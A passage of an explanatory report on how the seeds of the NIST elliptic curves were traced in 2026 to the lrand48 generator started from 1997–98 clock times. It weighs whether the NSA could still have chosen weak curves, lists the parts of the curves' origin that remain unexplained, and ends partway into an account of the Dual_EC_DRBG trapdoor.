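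Researchers have also looked for oddities in standard curves without a particular attack in mind. For *DiSSECT*, presented at a cryptography conference in 2022, Sedláček, Suchánek and Dufka collected the largest public database of standard curves and simulated more by following the standards' own procedures. They wrote over 20 tests, called traits, to compare the two groups. Some traits are classical algebraic properties, while others concern how software handles a curve.

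If a standard curve differs markedly from comparable simulated curves in some property, researchers have something to investigate. But a curve that looks ordinary could still be weak, because the tests only cover properties people have thought to measure. A weakness that only the NSA understood might not affect any of them.

The NIST curve P-224 has a publicly known flaw of a different kind, a poor twist. Some software accepts points from other people without checking that they lie on the curve, which lets an attacker send points from the twist instead. According to *How to manipulate curve standards*, an attacker could recover a private key this way in about 2⁵⁸ steps, but only if the software skips the check, reuses its keys and does its arithmetic in one particular way. The flaw isn't a sign of a rigged seed, because roughly one curve in seven over the same prime would fall to a similar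 attack within 2⁶⁰ steps.

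## What did the reconstruction find, and how certain is it?

Decades of work on the curves had not shown where the seeds came from. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic reported that they are the output of lrand48, an ordinary pseudorandom generator in the standard C library, started from the computer's clock. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get all five published seeds exactly, so there is no longer any serious doubt about how the NSA produced them.

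### How Claude found the generator

Some Anthropic employees had already searched for the joke that Solinas remembered hashing and, like everyone else, found nothing, according to Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, a summary of Anthropic's post. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that in October 2026 an employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. The story had been online for years, so the model may have seen it in its training data, but nothing in the request pointed to it. Claude found the answer in under half an hour, according to Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, a report in the Russian trade press.

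Claude guessed that a programmer in the 1990s would have used whatever random number generator came with the C language. It wrote a program to test whether pieces of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of such a generator, and some did.

The clue comes from how lrand48 produces its output. The generator stores a 48-bit number. For each output, it multiplies that number by a constant, adds another constant, keeps the last 48 bits of the result and returns the top 31 of those. Computers usually store this output in 32 bits, so the first bit is always 0. In hexadecimal, each group of eight digits therefore starts with a digit from 0 to 7.

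The published seed for B-233, one of the binary-field curves, shows the pattern:

74D59FF0 7F6B413D 0EA14B34 4B20A2DB 049B50C3

The five groups start with 7, 7, 0, 4 and 0, none above 7. The same is true of the seeds for B-283, B-409 and B-571, but the P-256 seed's groups start with C, 8, 6, 1 and 8.

A random seed has a one in 32 chance of showing the pattern, since five separate bits must all be 0. NIST's standard contains ten seeds, five for prime fields and five for binary fields. The chance that at least four of ten random seeds would show the pattern is one in 5,810, the figure Anthropic gives.

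On its own this would be weak evidence, because someone who checks enough possible patterns will eventually find a one-in-5,810 coincidence. But it was a good reason to look harder at lrand48. Claude worked back from the seeds to the number that had started the generator, which was a clock time.

The seeds of the five NIST curves were harder to trace because the program that made them kept only one byte of each output, which hides the zeros. Claude still found the starting numbers with a standard mathematical tool, and they were also clock times.

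Cook describes the whole search as mostly brute force, with some cleverness in deciding what to try. That understates the clue's importance, but brute force would have been enough for anyone who had guessed the generator. Covering every second between the earliest and latest dates, with as many candidates as the longest run needed, would mean generating about four trillion bytes, which a desktop machine can do in hours. People had the computing power to solve this long before 2026, but they were using it to test jokes as possible hash inputs.

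Finding the seeds did not involve breaking anything. Anthropic told readers to treat the result as "a fun closing chapter" and said nobody needed to do anything differently.

### How the program made a seed

Valsorda describes the procedure as very simple. In outline, the program did the following:

1. Read the clock and start the generator from the timestamp.
2. Draw 20 bytes, one at a time. These are the first candidate.
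3. Hash the candidate, find b and count the points on the curve, as X9.62 prescribes.
4. If the curve fails, draw the next 20 bytes and test those.

Valsorda calls the generator drand48, and Anthropic calls it lrand48. Both functions use the same 48-bit number and differ only in whether they return it as a fraction between 0 and 1 (drand48) or as a whole number (lrand48).

For P-256, the program drew 36,840 bytes, and the last 20 are the published seed. The procedure calls for 160-bit seeds, which explains their length, Weis's only piece of evidence for the hashing story.

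All five NIST curves come from runs of this kind, in the order below.

| Curve | Start of run (UTC) | Timestamp | Published candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 863966734 | 139th |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 871002724 | 1,136th |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 871696354 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 872952608 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 891607927 | 7,026th |

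The times come from the computer's clock, which may have been wrong. If it was right, the runs started on a Sunday morning, a Thursday evening, a Friday evening, a Saturday morning and an early Friday morning, in the local time of Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. Those are sensible times to start a slow job on a machine that nobody else needs. The P-224 run would have taken about two days on the desktop computer in the 1998 paper that Bernstein and Lange cite.

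Five more seeds trace back the same way. They belong to curves that X9.62 printed as examples but NIST did not adopt. The seeds for prime192v2 and prime192v3 come from the same run as the seed for P-192. After finding P-192 at the 139th candidate, the program continued and found prime192v3 at the 5,228th and prime192v2 at the 6,013th. The seeds for prime239v1, v2 and v3 come from a run that started three days earlier, on 15 May 1997, at the 2,185th, 2,320th and 3,048th candidates. Six clock readings therefore account for all ten seeds.

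### Why the candidate numbers are so high

In 2023, while still looking for a sentence with a counter, Valsorda estimated a 99% chance that the counter for P-256 was below 1,175, and that even the counter for P-521, the largest curve, was below 2,400. The real numbers are 1,842 for P-256 and 7,026 for P-224. These higher numbers might make a suspicious reader wonder whether the program was rejecting good curves until it found a particular kind.

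Most of the difference has an innocent explanation, which is that the estimate was too optimistic. For P-224, Bernstein, Lange and their co-authors found that about one curve in 270 has a prime number of points. But half of all candidates produce no curve, because the procedure needs a b that satisfies b²c = −27 (mod p), and only half of the numbers mod p have a square root. The rate is therefore about one in 540 candidates.

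Valsorda found that the program also rejected any curve whose number of points takes more bits to write than p does, a rule that X9.62 does not contain. The number of points could still exceed p, as it does for prime239v2, which the program accepted. The prime for P-224 is only just below 2²²⁴, so about half of the curves have too many points to fit in 224 bits. This lowers the rate again, to about one in 1,080.

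At that rate, a run of 7,026 candidates should contain six or seven acceptable curves. Valsorda's rerun found four, a shortfall that chance could easily produce. The published seed was the last of the four, and nobody has explained why the program skipped the other three.

### The binary-curve seeds

Claude found its first clue in the seeds for the binary curves. It traced four of the five, all except the one for B-163, to a slightly different program from the one used for the prime-field curves. This program made each seed from five whole outputs of lrand48, while the prime-field program took one byte from each of 20 outputs.

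The starting numbers fall in February 1984 if they are read as ordinary timestamps. The seeds cannot date from then, because elliptic-curve cryptography was not proposed until 1985. Doubling the numbers gives 17 April 1998, exactly two weeks after the run that produced P-224. According to Owen, Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the clock reading before using it.

Halving is a better explanation for the 1984 date than a badly set computer clock, although nobody knows why a programmer would do it. If the clock was wrong, it would be a coincidence that doubling the date leads to the month in which the NSA was finishing the other curves. The uncertainty affects only the date, because lrand48 produces the four seeds from the starting numbers whatever those numbers mean.

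Valsorda mentions the binary-field curves only in a postscript, saying "no one uses those, so who cares". He is right that they matter little in practice, since NIST has deprecated them, but the visible pattern appeared only in their seeds.

### Valsorda's check and the bounty

The Anthropic team claimed the bounty by email on 15 October 2026, at 01:07:51 UTC, a little over three years after Valsorda announced it. He gave the exact time because his rules awarded the prize to the first correct answer to reach his mail server.

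He checked the answer by writing his own version of the procedure in the programming language Go. It produced the ten published seeds at the stated positions when started from the six timestamps. He then published the program, and Anthropic's post includes a short one that does the same, so a sceptic can run either or write a third. This check doesn't require trusting Anthropic, Claude or the NSA, because the seeds have been in print since the 1990s and a wrong timestamp would produce different numbers.

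There turned out to be no hashed sentences to submit, but Valsorda still paid the full bounty. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Robinson (2026) confirmed on ISRG's behalf that the team had donated the tripled prize to ISRG.

Weis, who had done the most to collect the old story, also helped disprove it as a member of the Anthropic team. The team's ties to the bounty through Weis and Omidi might have been awkward if the contest had depended on judgement, but the answer can be tested by checking whether it reproduces the seeds.

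### Could the match be a coincidence?

A short calculation rules this out. The first of the six runs started on 15 May 1997 and the last on 3 April 1998. There are about 28 million seconds between them, which is a little less than 2²⁵. The longest run reached its 7,026th candidate, and 7,026 is less than 2¹³. So if someone started the generator at every second of that period and drew that many candidates each time, the total would be at most:

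2²⁵ × 2¹³ = 2³⁸ candidates

There are about 275 billion candidates, out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. If the NSA had made the P-256 seed in some other way, for example by hashing a joke, the chance of finding it among those candidates would be one in 2¹²², or roughly one in 5 × 10³⁶. Antipov also concludes that chance is practically excluded, because the generator reproduces all 160 bits.

Claude was free to try many kinds of program, including other generators, other ways of cutting the output into bytes, and other units of time. When the target is small, there is a real danger that anyone who tries enough explanations will find one that fits. Bernstein, Lange and their co-authors found a respectable-looking recipe that led to the digits BADA55 this way, in only about 2¹⁷ attempts.

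But a full seed is far harder to match by chance. If Claude had tried a billion different programs, or about 2³⁰, the number of candidates would rise to 2⁶⁸, and the chance of an accidental match would still be only one in 2⁹². Nobody can find a false explanation of an already published 160-bit number by searching, unless the explanation is itself nearly as long as the number.

Ten seeds contain 1,600 bits, but they can be reproduced from 322 bits and a few lines of code that are the same for every seed. The 322 bits consist of six starting numbers of 32 bits each and ten candidate numbers of 13 bits each.

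The starting numbers are also very unlikely to look like dates by chance. The generator accepts any 32-bit number, and read as timestamps, those numbers cover the 136 years from 1970 to 2106. If the programmer had typed in arbitrary numbers, the chance that all six would fall in 1997 or 1998, when the NSA was supplying curves to the standards committee, would be about one in 100 billion.

The seeds don't identify who ran the program. Robinson writes that two NSA engineers generated them, but the evidence is still Solinas's own emails, in which he said that Bob Reiter had written the code. Solinas was wrong about the method but right that the agency had produced the seeds with a program that kept trying until a curve passed.

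Cook goes further and concludes that Solinas found the seeds "in good faith". That may well be true, but the calculation cannot establish his intentions. Antipov is more careful and writes that the discovery does not prove mathematically that nobody was looking for a hidden property, though it makes a planted weakness much less plausible. The generator gives the same output whether its starting number came straight from the clock or from a person who tried a great many clock times and kept the one they liked.

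## Could a weak seed still have been picked?

A dishonest designer could still have picked a weak seed by trying many clock times, but probably only if at least one curve in a billion was weak. Valsorda worked out how much choice this method would have given the NSA.

### Counting the seeds within reach

Valsorda let the designer start the program at any second of 1997 or 1998. Those two years contain 63,072,000 seconds, a little under 2²⁶. After each start, the designer could wait for up to 16 acceptable curves to appear and take any one of them, which multiplies the choice by 2⁴:

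63,072,000 × 16 = 1,009,152,000 ≈ 2³⁰

So the designer had about a billion seeds to choose from, or "barely 30 bits of freedom". That number excludes candidates that failed the public tests, because anyone could have seen that their curves were unsuitable.

The method that Bernstein and Lange described in 2017 needs 70 bits, so the designer would have needed about a trillion times as many seeds to use it.

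Thirty bits might be enough for the simpler kind of cheating, in which the designer tries seeds until one leads directly to a weak curve. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* gives the chance of finding a weak curve as about Nε, where N is the number of curves the designer can choose among and ε is the fraction of curves that are weak, as long as Nε is small. With a billion seeds, the chances are as follows.

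| Share of acceptable curves that are weak | Chance that a weak one is within reach |
|---|---|
| One in a million | Practically certain |
| One in a billion | About 64% |
| One in a trillion | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One in a quadrillion | About 1 in a million |

For P-256, a weakness affecting one in a billion acceptable curves would cover about 2²¹⁹ curves. Koblitz and Menezes already thought it highly unlikely that researchers had overlooked a weak class a thousand times smaller. Bernstein and Lange's objection still applies, since the size of a class doesn't show how hard it is to discover, but a secret weakness would now also have to be common.

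A billion is also roughly the number of Brainpool-like curves that Bernstein, Lange and their co-authors could justify with plausible explanations. The reconstructed program therefore gives a cheat about as many choices as Brainpool's use of the digits of π and e. The rumoured joke would have given a cheat more choices, because Bernstein and Lange counted far more than a billion possible messages. The hosts of Security Cryptography Whatever would have accepted such a joke as an answer, so a clock time should satisfy them too.

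### The skipped candidates

Valsorda allowed for 16 acceptable curves per start because the program did not always take the first one. When he reran it, he found that 21 candidates up to the last published seed in each run met all the rules he knew of, and the NSA had published ten of them.

| Run | Acceptable | Published | Positions of the skipped candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime239v1, v2 and v3 | 8 | 3 | 36, 1,562, 2,491, 2,682, 2,863 |
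| P-192, prime192v2 and v3 | 5 | 3 | 2,198, 5,405 |
| P-521 | 1 | 1 | none |
| P-256 | 2 | 1 | 876 |
| P-384 | 1 | 1 | none |
| P-224 | 4 | 1 | 777, 1,485, 5,736 |

P-192, P-384 and P-521 each came from the first acceptable candidate in their run. P-256 came from the second, and P-224 from the fourth.

One of the rules that Valsorda applied is undocumented. It requires that a curve's order n (its number of points) be no longer in bits than p. The rule probably has a practical purpose, because signatures use arithmetic mod n. A 224-bit order fits exactly into seven 32-bit words of computer memory, while a 225-bit order needs an eighth.

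The rule matters only when p is extremely close to a power of two, as it is for P-192, P-224, P-384 and P-521. About half of the possible curves over those primes have an order that is one bit too long. The P-256 prime is about 2²²⁴ below 2²⁵⁶, and a curve's order can differ from the prime by only about 2¹²⁹, so no curve over that prime can break the rule. The same is true of the 239-bit curves. The other six published curves could have broken it, but none did, which would happen by chance about one time in 64.

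This rule doesn't explain the 11 skipped candidates in the table, because all of them satisfy it. Valsorda and the Anthropic team tried several explanations and found "no good fit".

One idea is that the program used the same generator for its tests. A common way to test whether a large number is prime, for example, is to try it against randomly chosen numbers. Drawing those numbers from lrand48 would have used up output that could otherwise have become candidates, so some good seeds would never have been tried. But every published seed starts at a whole multiple of 20 bytes from the beginning of its run, so the tests would have had to use up output in blocks of exactly that size. The skips are not regular either. If the tests had always used up every second block, the published candidates in a run would all have odd numbers or all have even numbers, but in the first run they are 2,185, 2,320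 and 3,048.

Valsorda also suggests a bug that gave the wrong answer half the time. Counting points was still at the limit of what software could do in 1997, so a mistake would not be surprising. If the program had a 50% chance of rejecting each good curve, it would have needed 20 good curves on average to produce the ten published ones, which is close to the 21 it used. But bugs usually have a trigger, and nobody has found anything that the 11 skipped curves share and the ten published ones lack.

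In both runs, the program passed over acceptable candidates and kept searching. The NSA having more curves than it needed doesn't explain this, because X9.62 printed three examples for each of the two smaller sizes, and the program could have stopped after the third acceptable candidate.

Owen reports that Anthropic thinks it implausible that the program applied a secret test to keep only curves the NSA could break, because so few candidates were skipped. The company admits that it doesn't know the criteria for skipping them, or whether the skips were intentional.

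A designer looking for a one-in-a-million weakness normally has to pass over about a million acceptable curves first. The NSA's program passed over 11 and kept 10, so a test for weakness would have let through about half of all acceptable curves. If the agency could break that many, it would have had little need to rig the standard, because about half of the random curves other people made would have been weak too.

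The secret test could also have been protective, like the unexplained numbers in DES, and rejected curves that the agency knew to be weak. This explanation has the same difficulty, because about half of all acceptable curves would then be weak in a way that no outsider has noticed. A harmless preference, such as one for curves that made some calculation slightly easier, is more believable.

Anyone who thinks of a possible test can try it on the 21 curves. A property that half of all curves have would separate the 10 published curves from the 11 skipped ones by chance only about once in two million attempts. A simple rule that separated them would therefore almost certainly be the right one.

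### Choosing the clock time

The small number of skipped candidates does not rule out the possibility that the NSA chose the clock time. Suppose the designer ran the program from a million different timestamps, looked at the first few acceptable curves from each, and published the one they could break. The published seed would still have few skipped candidates before it in its run. Owen acknowledges that someone could "in principle" choose a clock reading by trying many times.

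The designer wouldn't have had to wait for the right second, since the generator accepts any number. Unsuccessful attempts would have left no trace in the published seed. Reproducing a seed from a timestamp shows how the NSA made it, but not how many others the agency made and threw away.

Valsorda's count already includes all of those discarded runs. Each would have used a different timestamp, and he assumes the designer could have tried every second of the two years. He counts 63 million timestamps instead of six because the program may have run more than once, so that possibility adds nothing to the 30 bits.

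Some evidence suggests that the NSA did not search this way. A designer who used all of Valsorda's 16 positions would have been as likely to find a weak curve at the sixteenth as at the first. The five NIST curves all came from the first four positions, which would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening with a free choice among 16. A designer could have looked at just the first few curves from each start, but the search space would then have been smaller than 30 bits. Taking only the first acceptable curve from each start leaves 26 bits, or 63 million seeds.

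The times of day are also fairly ordinary. All six runs started between about 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. in Maryland, if the clock was right. If someone had picked the timestamps for their curves, without regard to the hour, all six would fall between those hours about one time in 25. This is weak evidence against picking, partly because the hours were chosen after seeing the times. A careful cheat could also have tried only daytime timestamps, which would have excluded less than half of the possible ones.

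A better argument is that a cheat would have had little reason to work this way. The standard allowed any 160-bit seed, and the NSA didn't publish the program or the timestamps, so a designer who expected the method to stay secret could have searched far more than a billion seeds. Even with this program, the simplest way to search a billion acceptable curves would have been to leave it running from one start. The published candidate's number would then probably have been in the hundreds of billions, instead of 1,842.

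Trying different clock times makes more sense if the designer wanted an innocent-looking explanation to give later. But the NSA never gave one, even when Bernstein asked Solinas about the seeds after the Snowden disclosures. It would be strange to limit a search to a billion seeds in order to have that explanation and then not use it.

This makes deliberate selection unlikely, but it depends on a guess about how a cheat would behave. The 30-bit count does not.

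### What if the designer could choose more?

Valsorda's count keeps the program fixed and varies only the timestamp and the position of the curve. But somebody also chose the generator, the way of cutting its output into bytes and the rules for accepting a curve. These choices should be counted separately, because *How to manipulate curve standards* showed that seemingly trivial choices can combine to give a million alternatives.

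The estimates below are rough and deliberately generous.

| Extra choice | Options | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any 32-bit starting number, whatever its date | 2³² instead of about 2²⁶ | 6 |
| Which ordinary generator to use | 8 | 3 |
| Which part of each output to keep | 16 | 4 |
| The order of bytes within the seed | 4 | 2 |
| Whether to apply the rule on the order's length | 2 | 1 |
| Which of the five NIST curves to rig | 5 | about 2 |

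Together these add about 18 bits, which brings the total to 48. That is still 22 bits short of the 2017 scenario, which needs about four million times as many seeds. With 48 bits, a designer searching directly could expect to find a weakness that affects one curve in 280 trillion, but would have to examine that many acceptable curves to find it.

Most of these extra bits are hard to use in practice. Six of them require an unrestricted starting number, but all six starting numbers fall in 1997 or 1998 when read as dates, which would almost never happen if someone had chosen freely among all 32-bit numbers. The rule on the order's length adds nothing for P-256, because every curve over its prime satisfies it.

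All ten prime-field seeds use the same generator and byte handling. The designer could have adjusted the program to get a weak P-256, but would then have had to use it for the other nine seeds too. Rigging all five NIST curves would have meant finding a suitable timestamp for each one. Rigging P-256 alone would have been easier, and probably worth more than rigging any of the others, so the shared program is only a partial protection.

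The NSA changed the program at least once, for the binary-field curves, so it is reasonable to count such changes as real alternatives. But a programmer in a hurry probably wouldn't have considered as many as eight generators and 16 ways of cutting up the output. Even if *How to manipulate curve standards* is a better guide and the program's details gave the designer a million alternatives, they would add about 20 bits to Valsorda's 30, for a total of only 50.

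### "Ruled out" and "much less plausible"

Valsorda writes that the findings "completely rule out the technique described by Bernstein and Lange". His claim covers only that method, which requires 70 bits, and the arithmetic supports it even with the generous additions above. Bernstein and Lange expected further work to reduce the computation the method needs, but to fit within 30 bits, an improved version would also have to need a trillion times fewer seeds.

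He adds that 30 bits are too few to target "a hypothetical small class of weak curves" or to build in a "nobody but us" backdoor. His count does not exclude a large class of weak curves, however. His claim about the backdoor is plausible, because a choice among a billion seeds leaves very little room to build in a secret key.

Anthropic makes a broader but weaker claim. According to Owen, the company says its findings make deliberate backdoors "much less plausible". That claim covers any kind of rigged seed, including one that leads directly to a curve in a large weak class. Nobody can rule out that last case by counting seeds, because the result depends on how common the unknown weakness is.

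For the suspicion to be true now, at least about one curve in a billion would need a weakness that the NSA knew about and outsiders still haven't found. The NSA would also have had to search through many invented clock times, even though an easier, less restricted search was available. Each of these is possible, but together they are very unlikely.

### Other verdicts

Antipov's more cautious verdict fits the evidence better than Cook's. Cook writes that the Anthropic team "showed that the NIST curves were not seeded with a backdoor" and calls the curves exonerated.

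The broadcaster Steve Gibson discussed the result on the podcast Security Now and found it strongly reassuring, according to TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the episode. The summary also calls the NSA's methods "routine, transparent". "Routine" is fair, but the methods weren't transparent, because for almost 30 years nobody outside the agency could see how it had made the seeds. Robinson also calls the answer reassuring and writes that it strengthens confidence in cryptography that secures much of the web.

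Several of those involved had a reason to want the seeds traced. ISRG received the prize money, Anthropic was reporting its own model's success, and Valsorda had set up the bounty partly because he thought the speculation was harming confidence in sound systems. But none of this affects the count, which anyone can check from the timestamps and the list of candidates.

Bernstein, Lange, Koblitz and Menezes worked out the competing arguments, so their verdicts would be the most useful. No published response to the October result from any of them has been found, though one of them may have commented somewhere less visible. Bernstein and Lange could still be dissatisfied, because their argument that a cheat could have searched through jokes for a weak seed applies equally to clock times. However, their figures for the 2017 method now count against the scenario they used to answer Koblitz and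 Menezes.

Menezes apparently suspects that the NSA knew by 2015 of a feasible but expensive attack on 256-bit curves (reported in Wang, 2026, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*). If he is right, the agency was further ahead of outsiders than he and Koblitz had thought. But the suspected attack would also work on Curve25519, which has no seed, so it would not be evidence that anyone had rigged P-256.

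In October, Valsorda recommended the NIST curves over Curve25519. By 2 December he was warning in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that both P-256 and Curve25519 were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". His new concern was about 256-bit curves in general, and he did not withdraw his conclusion about the seeds.

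## Which questions about the curves' origin are still open?

Apart from the skipped candidates, three things remain unexplained: where four of the five NIST base points came from, how the NSA made the seed of the binary-field curve B-163, and why Solinas remembered hashing a joke. B-163 could contain a backdoor, but hardly anyone uses it. The choice of base points could not have introduced one.

### The base points

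Like the seeds, the base points came without an explanation. According to Owen, Anthropic has now traced six of them, those of P-192 and the five ANSI curves, to the random-number generator in FreeLIP, a free C library by the mathematician Arjen Lenstra for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. Antipov notes that it is still unknown where the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521 came from.

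The use of FreeLIP for these curves is unsurprising. C's ordinary integers are far too small to hold a 192-bit number, so the NSA's programmer needed a large-integer library. A simple way to choose a base point is to pick x at random and check whether x³ − 3x + b has a square root mod p, which it does about half the time. On a curve with a prime number of points, any point found this way can serve as the base point.

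All six traced base points belong to curves from the two runs of May 1997, and the four untraced ones to curves from August 1997 and later. So the programmer probably changed the method for choosing base points that summer, perhaps by switching to another library or starting the generator differently.

A dishonest choice of base point would not have helped the NSA to find private keys. Suppose that the agency knew a special point G′ for which discrete logarithms were easy, and published it as the base point. Anyone who knew the trick could then find logarithms to every other base point G on the same curve. Given a point P, they would find the two numbers u and v for which P = uG′ and G = vG′. If P = dG, then P is also dvG′, so u = dv and d = u/v. In the usual notation:

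log_G(P) = log_G′(P) / log_G′(G) (mod n)

The division always works because n, the number of points, is prime.

The toy curve with 29 points shows this. The base point was G = (0, 2), and the problem was to find the multiplier that takes G to (17, 9). Suppose logarithms are easy only for G′ = (11, 9). The attacker learns that (17, 9) is 4G′ and (0, 2) is 10G′. The multiplier is therefore 4/10 mod 29, which is 12, because 10 × 12 = 120 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 29.

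If one base point makes the discrete logarithm problem easy, they all do, and the weakness is in the curve. The designer of P-256 could choose among almost 2²⁵⁶ base points, but that choice doesn't change the curve, so it adds nothing to Valsorda's count of 30 bits. For the same reason, users who generate their own base points, as NIST suggested they might, get no protection against a weak curve.

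The formula is about finding private keys, and forging a signature could in principle be easier. In 1996 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that forgery is sometimes easier for ElGamal signatures, an older relative of ECDSA that works with plain numbers mod p. If the designer chooses the generator (the equivalent of a base point) badly, an attacker can forge signatures without learning the key. But his method relies on small factors of p − 1, the size of the group, and the size of a NIST curve is prime, so it has no small factors.

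An attacker can also forge signatures if they can choose the base point after seeing the victim's public key, because they can pick one for which they know the matching private key. Windows allowed this until January 2020 because it did not properly check that a certificate used the standard base point. The NSA reported the flaw to Microsoft. The attack requires software that accepts a substitute base point, so it gives no advantage to whoever chose the standard one. NIST had published its base points by 1999, before today's keys existed.

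### The seed of B-163

B-163's seed is the only one of the ten NIST seeds that Claude could not trace. It lacks the pattern of zero bits that revealed the source of the other binary-field seeds, so it cannot consist of five whole outputs of lrand48. It may have come from another generator or from none.

This gap leaves room for tampering. The 30-bit limit depends on knowing the generator and the range of plausible clock times, and neither is known for B-163. Its designer could have tested as many seeds as the available computers allowed, as people once suspected for all the curves.

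But B-163 would have been a poor choice for a backdoor. It is the smallest of the five binary-field curves with seeds, and the best general attack on it takes only about 2⁸¹ steps, so it is too weak under current rules even if nobody manipulated its seed. NIST has deprecated the binary-field curves, including B-163, because they are little used. SafeCurves accepts only curves over prime fields, so it would reject B-163 wherever the seed came from.

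Proof that someone had rigged B-163 would be important evidence about the NSA's intentions in the late 1990s. It would not weaken P-256, which has a different seed with its own timestamp.

### Solinas and the joke

The prime-field seeds contradict Solinas's story that he and his colleagues made all the seeds by hashing a joke. Valsorda attributes the conflict to memory, which "can play tricks on everyone", and this is the best-supported explanation.

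Solinas was writing 17 years after the event about a program that Bob Reiter had written. In the emails that Bernstein and Lange (2024) published, he says he is unsure of both the counter and the wording. Much of what he remembered resembles the real procedure. The procedure uses SHA-1, though to hash the seed rather than to make it, and it adds 1 to a number between the first hash and the second. The program also kept producing new seeds until a curve passed. Only the joke matches nothing in the procedure, and two colleagues could easily have joked about asking for a raise without putting the joke into the program.

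Alternatively, they may have hashed a joke in an earlier attempt, then dropped the idea because the C library's generator was easier to use. This would explain why Solinas remembered something so specific. An earlier version of the program could have existed before the first traced run, which dates from 15 May 1997, but the only evidence for one is the story about the joke.

Solinas may also have been thinking of different curves. Among the ten NIST seeds, only B-163's could still be the hash of a sentence, and anyone can quickly test a guess by hashing it and comparing the result with that seed. But if Solinas meant B-163, he confused one curve with the whole set, because he wrote that they had made all the seeds this way. He could equally have meant curves that the NSA never published, though nobody has produced evidence of any.

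It would have been strange for Solinas to invent the joke to hide something, because the truth was more reassuring. A cheat would have had fewer seeds to choose from with the clock than with a joke. If Solinas had remembered the generator, he could have sent Bernstein six numbers and ended most of the argument in 2014.

The program's source code would be the best evidence, if a copy survives.

### What the agencies have said

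The NSA has not publicly explained how it chose the seeds, and NIST has published no records about the choice. In *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, filed through the public-records website MuckRock, Weis (2019) asked both agencies for any documents related to the choice of the curves. The request to NIST is dated 8 August 2019, a year later than Weis remembered in his 2023 account.

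NIST replied that it had no documentation, but a small mistake in the request may have led it to miss some. Weis said the curves, which had been in print since the 1990s, first appeared in FIPS 186-4, the 2013 edition of the standard. An official who took this literally might have searched files from the wrong decade, although the request also quoted the P-256 seed, which should have helped.

The NSA's answer was due on 6 September 2019. In April 2024 MuckRock still listed the request as awaiting a response.

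In their accounts of the October finding, Valsorda, Owen, Antipov and Robinson quote no comment from either agency. A statement that only confirmed the generator would add little, since anyone can already check that. The NSA's working files would be more useful, because they might show how many other runs the agency made and threw away, why the program skipped good candidates, and how the later base points and the B-163 seed came about. But Solinas and Reiter found no archives, so there may be nothing left to release.

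### Is an answer 26 years later good enough?

Anthropic describes the finding as "the end of years of speculation", and Cook also treats the suspicion as over. There is a good case for this view. A calculation that reproduces the seeds is as convincing in 2026 as it would have been in 2000, and the curves haven't changed, so whatever it shows about them was true all along. Although outsiders did the work, anyone can test their explanation, which makes it better evidence than an official statement that people would have had to take on trust.

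But SafeCurves also asks how users of standard curves can be assured that nobody generated the curves to be weak. Users have to decide whether to trust a curve when they adopt it, and for 26 years they had no way to check where these seeds came from. If NIST really had no documentation, it could not have told them. People who moved to other curves in the meantime made a reasonable decision on the evidence they had. Even Robinson, who welcomes the answer, writes that this kind of doubt "chips away at trust".

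The tracing also depended on luck. Claude could work backwards from the seeds because the programmer had used a weak generator and started it from a guessable number. Seeds made by rolling dice, or with a generator good enough for secret keys, would have been just as legitimate but impossible to trace. The reconstruction is strong evidence about these particular seeds, and the curves were probably not rigged. But the critics were right about the committee's procedure, which would have accepted rigged seeds too.

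NIST had a chance to address the complaint when it revised its standards. Bernstein and Lange sent the agency their objections in 2015 and 2016, in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*. Besides the seeds, they objected to the NSA's choices of primes, coordinates for sending points, methods for computing with points, and ECDSA itself.

NIST's *Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (2023), or SP 800-186, is the curve standard that came out of the revision. It keeps the older curves and prints each curve's seed and hash output c so that readers can repeat the old check, but it does not explain where the seeds came from. It also adds Curve25519, which has no seed, so people who distrust the NSA's seeds now have an alternative in NIST's own standard.

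Other researchers have dealt with several of the practical objections. Valsorda mentions signing methods that no longer need a good random number for each signature, arithmetic code with a mathematical proof of correctness, and addition formulas published in 2015 that work for any two points, with no separate rule for adding a point to itself. In October he described the tracing of the seeds as the last step in the curves' rehabilitation, "just in time for them to be retired" in favour of signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

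## How does the case compare with Dual_EC_DRBG?

For years the best argument for suspecting the seeds came from a different standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 2006. There is strong evidence that the NSA built a backdoor into it. The generator uses the NIST curves, so the two cases are easy to confuse. Schneier ended his 2023 post about the bounty by pointing out that the seeds were not the constants from the backdoored generator.

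A rigged curve would have required a mathematical discovery that nobody outside the NSA is known to have made in 1997, whereas the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG needs only one line of algebra.

### How the generator works

A random number generator used to make keys starts from a small amount of true randomness collected from the hardware. It keeps an internal number, the state, from which it calculates its output and its next state. Anyone who learns the state can predict the later output. lrand48 is useless for making keys because its output reveals most of its state.

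The internal state of a random number generator used to make keys must stay secret even from people who see some of its output. People often can see some of it, because programs send some random numbers over the network unencrypted. For instance, when a browser opens a secure connection, each side sends the other an unencrypted random number, then uses further random numbers to agree on a key.

Dual_EC_DRBG normally works on P-256, with two fixed points called P and Q. P is the curve's usual base point, and Q is an extra point that the NSA supplied. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the procedure. If the current state is s, the generator does the following:

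1. Compute the point sQ and take its x-coordinate, a number of 256 bits.
2. Drop the first 16 bits and output the other 240.
3. Compute the point sP. Its x-coordinate is the next state.

Recovering s from sQ means solving the discrete logarithm problem on P-256, so the output seems to hide the state well. But the generator is thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

### The trapdoor

P and Q lie on a curve with a prime number of points, so there is always some number e for which P = eQ. Suppose that someone knows e and sees the point sQ. They can multiply it by e:

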